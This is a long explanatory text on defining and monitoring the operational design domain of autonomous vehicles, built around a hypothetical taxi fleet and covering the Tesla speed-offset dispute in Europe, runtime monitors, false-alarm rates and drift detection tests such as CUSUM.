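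Measuring the margin by which a system meets a limit is more useful than recording only a pass or a fail. A taxi that must stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead passes with a gap of 2.01 seconds, but its engineers would like to know how close it came to failing. They can also run thousands of simulated trips and look for the one with the smallest margin, where the software came closest to breaking the rule.

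This calculation can mislead, however. Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, a taxi that reaches 52 km/h for one second gets the same margin of −2 as one that drives at 52 for ten minutes. Tern could rewrite the rule so that no taxi may exceed the limit for more than three seconds, but that would permit two seconds at 90. The rule probably needs to cap both the speed and the time spent over the limit. Combining margins in different units can also mislead. Rainfall 1 mm per hour below its limit and a speed 1 km/h below its limit both give a margin of 1, although the first margin is a quarter of the limit and the second is a fiftieth. Engineers usually scale the margins before comparing them.

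Even the word "limit" needs a definition. In a text on intelligent speed assistance, which tells drivers the speed limit, the Council of the EU distinguishes the "applicable" limit, the legal maximum for that road and type of vehicle, from the "perceived" limit, the one the car's system has worked out. If a taxi misses a sign, takes a 50 zone for a 70 zone and drives at 65, its margin is +5 against the perceived limit and −15 against the applicable one. A program that relies on the same perceived limit would report no problem. Tern's table therefore uses the applicable limit and names the city's register as a second source.

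### Conditions that nobody can fully list

Everything so far depends on engineers being able to write down what matters, and often they cannot. That may be why they used machine learning. Nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers train a model on examples. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that machine learning is mostly used where engineers cannot specify the domain well.

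Dario and colleagues give the example of a model that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. Engineers can describe the conditions for the aircraft by its position, its speed and the weather. The model receives only an image, so the relevant conditions for it are brightness, contrast, and the size and position of the runway in the frame. They describe earlier work that translated between the two by using geometry to convert the aircraft's position into the place where the runway should appear in the image, and by listing the visible features that people use to recognise a runway.

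Tern can attempt a similar translation for its pedestrian detector. At 50 km/h, a taxi travels 13.9 metres per second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 3.5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 41 metres to stop. In a simple camera model, an object's height in the image equals the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall at 41 metres is about 27 pixels high. The vehicle's limits on speed and rain therefore imply a limit on the data: the detector must reliably find people only 27 pixels high in pictures taken in the rain. The engineers could not have derived this requirement from "Visibility of at least 200 m".

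The limits never capture the purpose completely, though. A low sun on a wet street can hide a pedestrian in glare while every row of Tern's table stays within its limits. If the training images included few such scenes, the input is unfamiliar to the model even though the vehicle is inside its ODD. Dario and colleagues add that unfamiliar data are only a rough guide to error, because a model may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Tern therefore needs separate checks for whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model works on that input. Tern could add a row for the angle of the sun, but it would still have to anticipate other such cases. The alternative is to detect unfamiliar inputs without naming them in advance.

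### Limits that are too narrow or too wide

Tern could have set its rain limit at 1 mm per hour. Suppose that Westhaven's rain exceeds 1 mm per hour in 8% of service hours and 4 mm in 1%. With 100 taxis working 17 hours a day, a 1 mm limit would remove an average of 136 taxi-hours a day, and a 4 mm limit would remove 17. Besides losing fares, a taxi that reaches its limit in the middle of a trip has to stop somewhere, and a stationary car in wet evening traffic is a hazard. Staff who deal with dozens of needless stops will also be tempted to raise the limit without running new tests.

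A limit of 20 mm per hour would cause few stops, but it would allow driving in rain in which Tern had never tested its brakes. If a taxi's sensors worked poorly at 15 mm per hour, the taxi would still be within its limits, so a monitor that checked only those limits would raise no alarm. Waymo's flooded road was a similar case, because it was still within the approved scope.

A limit that is too narrow also gets noticed sooner, because passengers complain on the first wet day, while one that is too wide may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. This is a good reason to start with narrow limits and widen each one only after evidence supports it.

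A table of limits can also permit too much even when every row is reasonable. Listing each range separately allows every combination, including the darkest hour with the heaviest rain on the fastest road. Five conditions with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, and a company is unlikely to test them all equally. Tern therefore halves its rain limit after dark. Terms such as "light rain" and "moderate fog" in Nuro's California listing make this problem harder to see, because a program cannot check them until someone supplies figures.

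### Tesla's speed offset in Europe

In 2026, European authorities spent months arguing over how the speed limit should apply to Tesla's driver-assistance system, then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), even though the speed limit looks like the easiest row in Tern's table.

The system steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, stressed that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. It approved the system for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, under a procedure for new technology that does not fit existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs,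 checked Tesla's own data, and found the system at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously.

The approved version had a Speed Offset setting. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explained that drivers could use it to let the car exceed the speed limit it had detected by up to 50%, so up to 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The car would not hold that speed constantly, as cruise control would, because it kept adjusting to the situation. On Finnish motorways, it could not exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h.

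The Swedish Transport Administration objected to the feature in a letter of 30 April to the EU committee that would vote on the system. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) quotes the administration's warning that letting automated systems routinely break speed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". The administration wanted the committee to vote no unless Tesla removed the feature.

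Traficom set out two arguments for keeping it. The system sometimes misreads the speed limit, and without some flexibility the car might then travel too slowly. Tesla also argued that a car driving strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic when everyone around it is speeding.

The argument about misread signs supports some means of correction, but a percentage offset also raises the permitted speed where the car has read the sign correctly. The system has a separate function that follows the flow of traffic when the detected limit is uncertain. Tesla's other argument supports a different rule, under which the car keeps pace with surrounding traffic. The Etzionis had imagined a car that learned to do this against its instructions, whereas here the manufacturer was asking regulators to approve something close to it. There may be a safety case for such a rule, but it should require its own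 evidence. Traficom did not dispute the system's safety benefits in general. It noted that the offset also allows deliberate speeding, which is already very common in Finland, and that a system based on deep learning may perform poorly in situations for which it has not been trained.

Other authorities thought the speed limit was a rule for the driver. Denmark's road authority said that drivers had full responsibility for keeping to the limit, and an Estonian official cited the driver's ultimate responsibility as the reason for approving the system despite concerns about speeding. On this view, the software has not broken the limit when the driver chooses an offset. Sweden held that the software should observe the limit too. Engineers building a monitor have to know which rule applies, because that can determine whether a trip passes.

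The table shows how much the result depends on which version of the rule is used. It applies three versions to a car that has read the sign correctly and records the speeds from the earlier example, 47, 49 and 52 km/h, in a 50 km/h zone.

| Rule | Highest permitted speed | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 50 km/h | −2 |
| Limit plus 10% | 55 km/h | +3 |
| Limit plus 50% | 75 km/h | +23 |

In September the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, also objected. Its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the European Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions.

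Tesla then partly gave way, and in early November RDW approved a maximum offset of 10%, which resets to zero each time the car starts, with the other speed functions off by default. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) reports that RDW saw no need to amend the approval because the original conditions still applied. The same approval could therefore cover both 75 and 55 km/h in a town, though a driver would notice the difference. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that drivers now have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h and get earlier warnings when their attention slips.

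The smaller offset won over some critics. Germany had said it would support the system if Tesla changed the name and capped the offset at 10%. On 4 December France's transport minister announced that the country would vote in favour, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports. But the change does not meet the demand in the Swedish letter, because it still allows speeds up to 10% above the limit.

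The committee is due to take up the matter on 15 December 2026, after a postponement reported in late November (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. By early December twelve countries had recognised the Dutch approval, but most were small, and according to Jakobi the Commission said in a letter that further technical changes were needed before an EU-wide release. If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals will lapse after six months. If it approves the system, the Commission will have to adapt the general vehicle rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same exemption.

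## Recognising conditions outside the limits

Once Tern has written its limits, its taxis need to detect within seconds that they have crossed one. An ODD exit is the moment when actual conditions stop meeting the ODD, whether or not the system detects it. A taxi with a broken rain sensor still leaves its ODD in a downpour, but it raises no alarm.

### From a sensor reading to a decision

To check a limit, the system senses the condition, estimates its value and the uncertainty of that estimate, compares the estimate with the permitted range, and decides whether to raise an alarm.

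A condition is hardest to detect when no sensor measures it directly. For example, software has to work out from camera images whether water covers a lane. Sensors also produce errors. Gadd, in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, mentions lens flare and dirt on camera lenses, as well as obstructed views, which affect cameras and lasers more than radar. Radar works less well on straight roads with few junctions, where one stretch looks much like another. It therefore helps to measure an important condition in two different ways.

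Sensor uncertainty matters most near a limit. Suppose Tern's rain sensor reads 3.6 mm per hour and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The true rate then has about a 16% chance of exceeding the limit of 4 mm per hour. To keep that chance below 5%, Tern has to raise the alarm at any reading above 4 − 1.645 × 0.4, or about 3.3 mm per hour. If the standard deviation were only 0.1, the taxis could keep driving up to a reading of about 3.8 mm per hour.

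Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, worked through these steps for a driverless parking system. They gave each condition a unit and boundaries, so that snow counts as heavy when visibility falls below half a kilometre. While the car drives, a Bayesian network, which is a map of causes and effects with probabilities attached, uses current measurements to estimate how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly in those conditions, and how uncertain that estimate is. The network can account for combinations of conditions, such as rain at dusk, whereas a list of separate limits treats each condition on its own.

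They also used simulated drives to learn where the boundaries should be. One learned rule applies to a car travelling above 57 km/h in very heavy rain. If the rule measures fog by visibility, as their table of conditions does, it places the car outside the ODD when visibility is better than about 2.6 km and inside when it is worse. This is probably an artefact of the simulated data, and engineers should check for such oddities before a vehicle relies on learned limits.

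A correct decision can come too late to be useful. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo taxis could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams. Weather forecasts and reports from other cars can give a fleet more notice than each vehicle's sensors.

### Three kinds of monitor

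In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Hodge, Paterson and Habli describe a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the detector may have had too few training images to learn it. The detector may also have failed to learn some other sign because of how its developers set up the training. These problems need different monitors, which Dario and colleagues divide into three kinds.

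| What the monitor checks | Example of an alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions, such as place and weather | The taxi is outside its mapped area | Conditions that nobody listed, and model errors inside the limits |
| Model inputs, compared with the training data | Glare makes an image unlike the training images | Errors on familiar images |
| Model outputs and internal signals | A pedestrian vanishes in one image and reappears in the next | Errors that look plausible |

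Checks on stated conditions are the easiest to inspect because most are simple rules. The second kind of check is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those a model was trained or tested on. It can detect conditions that Tern's table does not list, such as low sun on a wet street.

Output checks flag implausible results, such as a pedestrian ten metres tall. They can also use the model's confidence score, although neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong outputs. If the detector misses a pedestrian, its output shows an empty road, which is plausible, so a plausibility check will not catch the error.

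### A score for unfamiliar images

Many of the detectors that Hodge and colleagues reviewed measure how far an input lies from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is a list of properties of the new image, such as its brightness, and μ is the list of their averages over the training images. The matrix Σ records how much each property varies and how the properties vary together. For a single property, D is the number of standard deviations between the new image's value and the average.

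For two properties, let a and b be their distances from average in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them. The formula becomes:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose brighter scenes in Tern's training images also show more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image from a sunny noon is two standard deviations above average on both properties, so D is about 2.1. An image with low sun on a wet road is just as bright, but glare has washed out the detail and the number of edges is two standard deviations below average, so D is about 6.3. Each property is equally far from its average in both images, so the glare can be detected only from the combination of the two.

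Tern then has to choose a threshold. If the two properties follow a joint bell curve, 99% of training images have a distance below about 3.03. A threshold of 3.03 would flag the glare and pass the sunny noon, but it would also flag one in a hundred ordinary images.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on their model for finding a runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of their initial 12,212 synthetic training images met the ODD they had defined. They removed the others, trained a small object detector on most of the images that met it, and tested the detector on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

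Each image had to pass the monitors in sequence. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against a permitted approach path. The operational design domain also covered weather, but the monitor could not check this because the data contained no weather records. Another measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the image is), and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The last compared the detector's internal signals with those it had produced when it was correct.

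Without monitors, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. The table gives the results as percentages of all the images.

| Monitor in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Stated conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal signals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

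Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors. Their combined gain was almost the sum of their individual gains, so they mostly caught different errors. But they also rejected 40.8% of all the images, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without monitors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left missed errors at about 12% of all images, not much worse than the 10.5% with the monitors.

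The image-property monitor did much better when Dario and colleagues deliberately degraded the images. In the thickest artificial fog, the detector made errors on 29.3% of images and the monitor missed only 1.2%. It did this by rejecting almost every image, including about 94% of those the detector had handled correctly. It did badly on a moderate frosted-glass blur, where the detector made errors on 38.6% of images and the monitor missed errors on 32.7%. The internal-signal monitor failed on images with heavy noise, probably because the noise disturbed the detector's internal signals as well as its answers.

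Dario and colleagues concluded that monitors which reject so many good results are not ready for safety-critical systems. They chose simple methods to illustrate the three kinds, and they judged each image separately, although a real aircraft could compare a series. The experiment is better evidence that the monitors complement one another than of how well the best available monitors perform.

### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

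The high rejection rates illustrate a conclusion of the survey by Hodge and colleagues, that some researchers treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe". The survey gives the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A building with black ceilings is unfamiliar, but the colour doesn't matter for avoiding collisions, so the robot should carry on. An ideal detector would ignore such differences, but the survey lists how to do this as an unsolved problem.

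Failing to flag an unfamiliar object is more dangerous than flagging a familiar one. An object that is new to the model but shares its shape or texture with familiar ones is much harder for detectors to recognise as new than an obviously strange image.

In their survey, Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that works correctly 99% of the time may still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. For a safety-critical system, missing an unfamiliar input usually matters more than raising a false alarm, but too many false alarms slow the system down and make its operators distrust it. They therefore want developers to specify both error rates in advance instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

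The specification should also state how quickly the detector must run. Very few of the reviewed papers reported how long the detector took, and even fewer considered the worst case. A taxi at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second, so an accurate detector may still be useless if it takes too long.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes detectors that are themselves neural networks from its method, because each would need its own training, safety assurance and ODD. This favours simple monitors where they are good enough, although they may be unable to recognise a new kind of object.

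### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose that a taxi is outside its ODD for 1 minute in every 1,000, and that its monitor catches 99% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 minutes of driving:

| | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 100 | 99 |
| Inside the ODD | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

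Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%. Tern's 100 taxis each work 17 hours a day, so this monitor would produce about 1,020 false alarms a day, or ten per taxi. Staff who find that ten out of eleven alarms are false will soon stop taking them seriously.

An alarm still raises the chance that the taxi is outside its ODD from 0.1% to 9%. That may justify slowing down or taking a second measurement, even if it does not justify stopping in traffic.

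Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few exits. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary minutes instead of 1%, about half of its alarms would be correct. Tern could also require two monitors to agree. If each had the original error rates and their errors were independent, 91% of the joint alarms would be correct, but the share of missed exits would rise from 1% to 2%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, if both monitors use the same camera.

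A rate per minute also covers many decisions, since a monitor that checks ten images a second makes 600 a minute. To keep false alarms to 1% of minutes, it could wrongly flag only about 0.0017% of images if errors in different images were independent. The real requirement is looser because successive images look alike, so their errors tend to occur together. Even so, a monitor that wrongly flags 31% of images, as the combination in the runway experiment did, would need to improve greatly before it could be used to stop a taxiing aircraft.

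### Rapid switching at a boundary

A vehicle close to a limit may cross it many times in a few minutes. If Tern's rain readings run 3.9, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2 and 3.8 mm per hour, a monitor with a single threshold at 4 changes its output four times. The taxi could start to pull over, set off, and start to pull over again, which would be worse than driving on or stopping.

The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means setting separate thresholds for leaving and returning. Tern could declare an exit above 4 mm and allow a return only after ten minutes below 3 mm. The same five readings would then produce one exit and no return.

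Averaging also smooths out brief changes, but it delays the alarm. Tern averages rainfall over five minutes. If steady rain of 5 mm per hour starts suddenly, the average takes four minutes to reach the limit, and by then a taxi at 50 km/h has travelled more than three kilometres. This delay may be acceptable for rain slightly over the limit, but a monitor for water across the lane needs to react at once.

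The standards differ in how strictly they treat the ODD border. As Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, ISO 34503 calls for a minimal risk manoeuvre (the drive to a safe stop) or a handover to a person when the vehicle reaches the border. J3016 allows brief operation outside the ODD after a rapid change, such as bad weather or obscured lane markings, and does not necessarily count this as an exit.

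For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) does not require a car that "only appears to leave the ODD" to go into a minimal risk condition if the system then confirms that it is still inside. The regulation gives the example of a temporary error in the car's estimated position. The estimate might jump three metres, for instance, and place a stationary car beyond the wall of the car park.

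This rule is sensible for a car park, where the regulation limits cars to 30 km/h. However, it sets no limit on how long a car may keep driving before the system confirms its position. In three seconds of doubt, a car would travel 25 metres at that speed and 83 metres at 100 km/h on a motorway. The rule also covers only apparent exits, so it does not permit the system to ignore a real exit because it is short.

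### Heavy snow and the automated truck

Failures to notice that a system has left its operational design domain (ODD) are harder to count than false alarms, which leave a record. To find out how often these failures happen, the system's makers need to split detection into parts that they can measure. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs. The truck's ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall.

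A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim in this part of the safety case is that the truck poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Narrower claims support it, and each can fail separately.

| Claim | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| The truck identifies the type of road correctly | Share of road sections it labels wrongly |
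| It determines snowfall correctly | Share of heavy snowfall it fails to detect |
| It classifies forbidden conditions as an ODD exit | Share of known exits it classifies as normal driving |
| An exit leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre | Share of manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition |

Loba and colleagues propose the measurements for snowfall and manoeuvres, and the other two follow the same pattern. The general template they started with had no claim about manoeuvres, so they added one and treated the omission as a fault in the template. The claim matters because a car can detect a hazard and still drive on, as the Waymo car did when it detected the water on the flooded road.

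The example contains no test results, but invented figures can show how the claims combine. Suppose the truck detects 97% of cases of heavy snowfall, classifies 99% of those it detects as an exit, and starts a manoeuvre in 99% of those it classifies as an exit. It then responds to 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 95%, of all cases, which is lower than the rate for any single step.

The operator cannot tell from the truck's own records how often it failed to detect snow. That requires an independent source, such as a roadside weather station or a person reviewing the video, and data from many snowfalls. If the truck detects all of 300 separate snowfalls, the operator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. But heavy snow is outside the truck's operational design domain (ODD), so trucks that keep to their limits will rarely meet it, and much of the evidence will have to come from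 simulation or from test drives with a person at the wheel.

Loba and colleagues would track the share of snowfall that the system fails to detect as a safety performance indicator (SPI), a measure whose threshold is set so that crossing it undermines a stated safety claim. If the share exceeds the threshold, the company may find that it set the threshold badly, or it may have to change the sensors or narrow the operational design domain (ODD).

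### Exits that the system does not perceive

When a driving system fails to detect that it has left its specified limits, it raises no alarm and never starts its fallback, so the vehicle continues at full speed in conditions it was not designed for. The Tesla driver-assistance system whose speed settings divided European regulators may have done this in the United States.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. FSD has software that should detect when its cameras are working badly and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

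Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. If the driving software and the check on visibility both depend on the cameras, the same glare can disable both. The driver is supposed to be the independent check, but the circumstances suggested to NHTSA that drivers may not have known the system was in difficulty. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not reached a final conclusion. In March 2026 it moved the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, to a more detailed stage.

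In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla to report separately how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction to visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to keep driving and to alert the driver, and how long passes between the alert and the moment the system disengages. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during each second of delay. A single figure for the whole delay would not show whether Tesla needs better detection or an earlier warning.

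When a system fails to recognise that it has left its limits, the event can also be missing from the company's statistics. NHTSA found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented consistent identification of relevant crashes, which could have led to under-reporting. Systems can also fail to recognise conditions other than poor visibility. The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, for example, may not have recognised the construction zone.

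One defence is to require positive evidence that conditions are acceptable. Tern could treat a street as outside the ODD unless its taxi can confirm 200 metres of visibility, so that a failed measurement has the same effect as fog. This would produce more false alarms and work only for conditions on Tern's list. NHTSA also asked Tesla which kinds of reduced visibility its system cannot recognise. Tesla can name those it has found in tests and crashes, but it cannot list those that nobody has come across.

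## Detecting gradual change across a fleet

A fault can make every vehicle in a fleet slightly worse without showing up on any one trip. Suppose Tern's taxis break a traffic rule about once per million miles, and the rate rises to three over some months. Nearly every trip still goes well, and each violation looks like the ones before it. Tern can find the change only by counting violations across the whole fleet, and the time this takes depends on how far the fleet drives. At an average of 15 miles per hour for 17 hours a day, 100 taxis cover 25,500 miles a day, or a million miles in about 39 days.

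### Changes in inputs, correct answers and behaviour

Hodge and colleagues distinguish several kinds of shift in the data a model receives. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. A camera mounting that works loose, for example, makes the images shakier each month. In a concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes. If Westhaven passed a law that cars must give way to buses pulling out from stops, the same images would require a different response. In a label shift, the mix of correct outputs changes, as when a new type of vehicle appears on the roads. The system's own behaviour can also change, for example if a new release leaves shorter gaps to the car ahead.

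| What changes | Can Tern detect it without knowing the correct answers? |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes, by comparing new images with old ones |
| The correct output for the same input | No |
| Behaviour | Yes, if a written limit covers it |

The answer is no because a model's outputs depend on its inputs, so if the inputs keep the same pattern, the outputs do too. Only the number of mistakes changes, and Tern cannot count mistakes until it learns the correct answers. Tern can get some of these automatically. If the software predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds, the taxi can check the prediction three seconds later. But someone may have to watch the video to find out whether the detector missed a child at the kerb.

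A change in a model's inputs may be harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network to read handwritten digits and then altered the images in several ways. They counted an alteration as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than ten percentage points. Only moving the digit within the image did so consistently, although to a person this looks milder than blurring the digit or drawing a zigzag across it. An alarm triggered by any change in the inputs would have gone off for all three.

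### Safety performance indicators

The engineer Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. It requires companies to decide in advance what they will measure. The standard ties each safety performance indicator (SPI) to a claim in the safety case, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains. Tern might claim that its taxis keep a safe distance, measure the share of driving time they spend less than two seconds behind another vehicle, and set the threshold at 0.1%. If the share exceeds that threshold, the claim no longer holds. How smoothly the taxis corner matters to passengers, but it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

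The claim can also fail while the SPI stays within its threshold. If the taxis stop detecting motorcycles, they will not record the times they follow one too closely. The company also chooses the threshold itself. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case. The Flight Safety Foundation found that aviation organisations vary widely in how they define and use SPIs.

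UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading indicators, which should give warning before anyone gets hurt. Leading indicators include hard braking, traffic violations and unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard. Waymo found its school-bus fault through a leading indicator, before any collision.

A leading indicator is useful only if it tracks the harm it is meant to predict, but a change in the rate of hard braking can have several causes. The rate may rise because the software detects pedestrians too late, or because a new cycle lane has brought more cyclists onto the route. It may also fall because the software has stopped detecting pedestrians at all. A team under pressure to improve the figure could simply make the cars brake more gently. Counting rule violations avoids some of this ambiguity, but a rule may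 have little to do with injuries.

UL 4600 therefore strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the crashes that followed. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves with "meta-SPIs". One meta-SPI flags any loss that occurs when no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. Each such loss is evidence, though only after the fact, that the company has been measuring the wrong things.

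### The cumulative-sum test

Even with a good indicator, a single count says little. At a true rate of one violation per million miles, about 8% of million-mile blocks would contain three or more by chance. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses until chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

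Here x(t) is the number of violations in block t, k is an allowance subtracted from every block, and h is the alarm threshold. S starts at zero and can never fall below it, so a run of months with few violations does not hide a later rise.

The value of k depends on the two rates Tern wants to distinguish. If violations occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of x is 3ˣe⁻² times as likely at a rate of 3 as at a rate of 1. This ratio equals 1 when x = 2 / ln 3, or about 1.82. Tern therefore sets k to 1.82, so that counts of two or more raise S and counts of zero or one lower it.

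In the following example, h is 5 and the true rate rises from 1 to 3 after the fourth block.

| Block (million miles) | Violations | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.36 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.72 (alarm) |

After the rise, S grows by an average of 3 − 1.82 = 1.18 per block, so it should reach 5 after about 5 / 1.18 = 4.2 million miles. Tern's taxis need five and a half months to drive that far, while a fleet of 3,000 would need less than six days.

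Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. When S exceeds h, the counts since S last left zero are more than 3ʰ times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Gary Lorden that uses this ratio to guarantee an average distance of at least 3ʰ million miles to a false alarm while the rate stays at 1.

| h | Expected delay (million miles) | Average distance to a false alarm (million miles) |
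|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | At least 27 |
| 5 | 4.2 | At least 243 |
| 7 | 5.9 | At least 2,187 |

Raising h by one adds about 0.85 million miles of delay and triples the guaranteed distance. Tern would take about three years to cover 27 million miles and 26 years to cover 243 million, so a threshold of 3 may be the better choice if investigating an alarm costs little.

The size of the rise matters far more than h. With k at 1.82, S would still tend back towards zero after a rise to 1.5 violations per million miles, and an alarm would come only by chance. Tern could tune the test to that smaller rise by setting k to 1.23, but to keep the guarantee of 243 million miles it would then need an h of about 13.5. The expected delay would be 51 million miles, or more than five years of driving.

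Crashes make a poor early warning because they are rare. If injury crashes are 50 times rarer than violations and their rate also triples, the same test needs 50 times the distance, about 212 million miles, which would take Tern's fleet 23 years to drive.

### Detectors that estimate their own baseline

CUSUM requires Tern to know the normal rate in advance. The Page-Hinkley test avoids this by comparing each observation with the average of all the data so far. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent data and splits it in two at different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part.

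*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compared these methods with a new one, PITMonitor, on 10,000 simulated data streams that each changed after 2,500 observations. PITMonitor tracks calibration, meaning whether events that a model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The delays below are in observations and exclude streams in which the detector had already raised a false alarm.

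| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change spreading in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |

Page-Hinkley's short delays mean little, because they come from the 0.4% of streams in which it had raised no alarm before the change. Farran ran it with the software library's default settings, so the result is mainly a reason to tune those settings before use. ADWIN was faster and less prone to false alarms than PITMonitor, but its guarantee applies to one window at a time, so false alarms can accumulate as the stream gets longer. PITMonitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however long it runs, provided that the data are stable until the change. A company with staff to check an occasional false alarm may still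 prefer ADWIN's speed.

### Checking every day

The false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to a single look at the data. If Tern runs a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and each day's data are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that stays valid however often someone checks it. Before launch, it calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate. After launch, it keeps updating a lower bound on the average error rate since launch, which is designed to hold at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance that the company chooses. If performance stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

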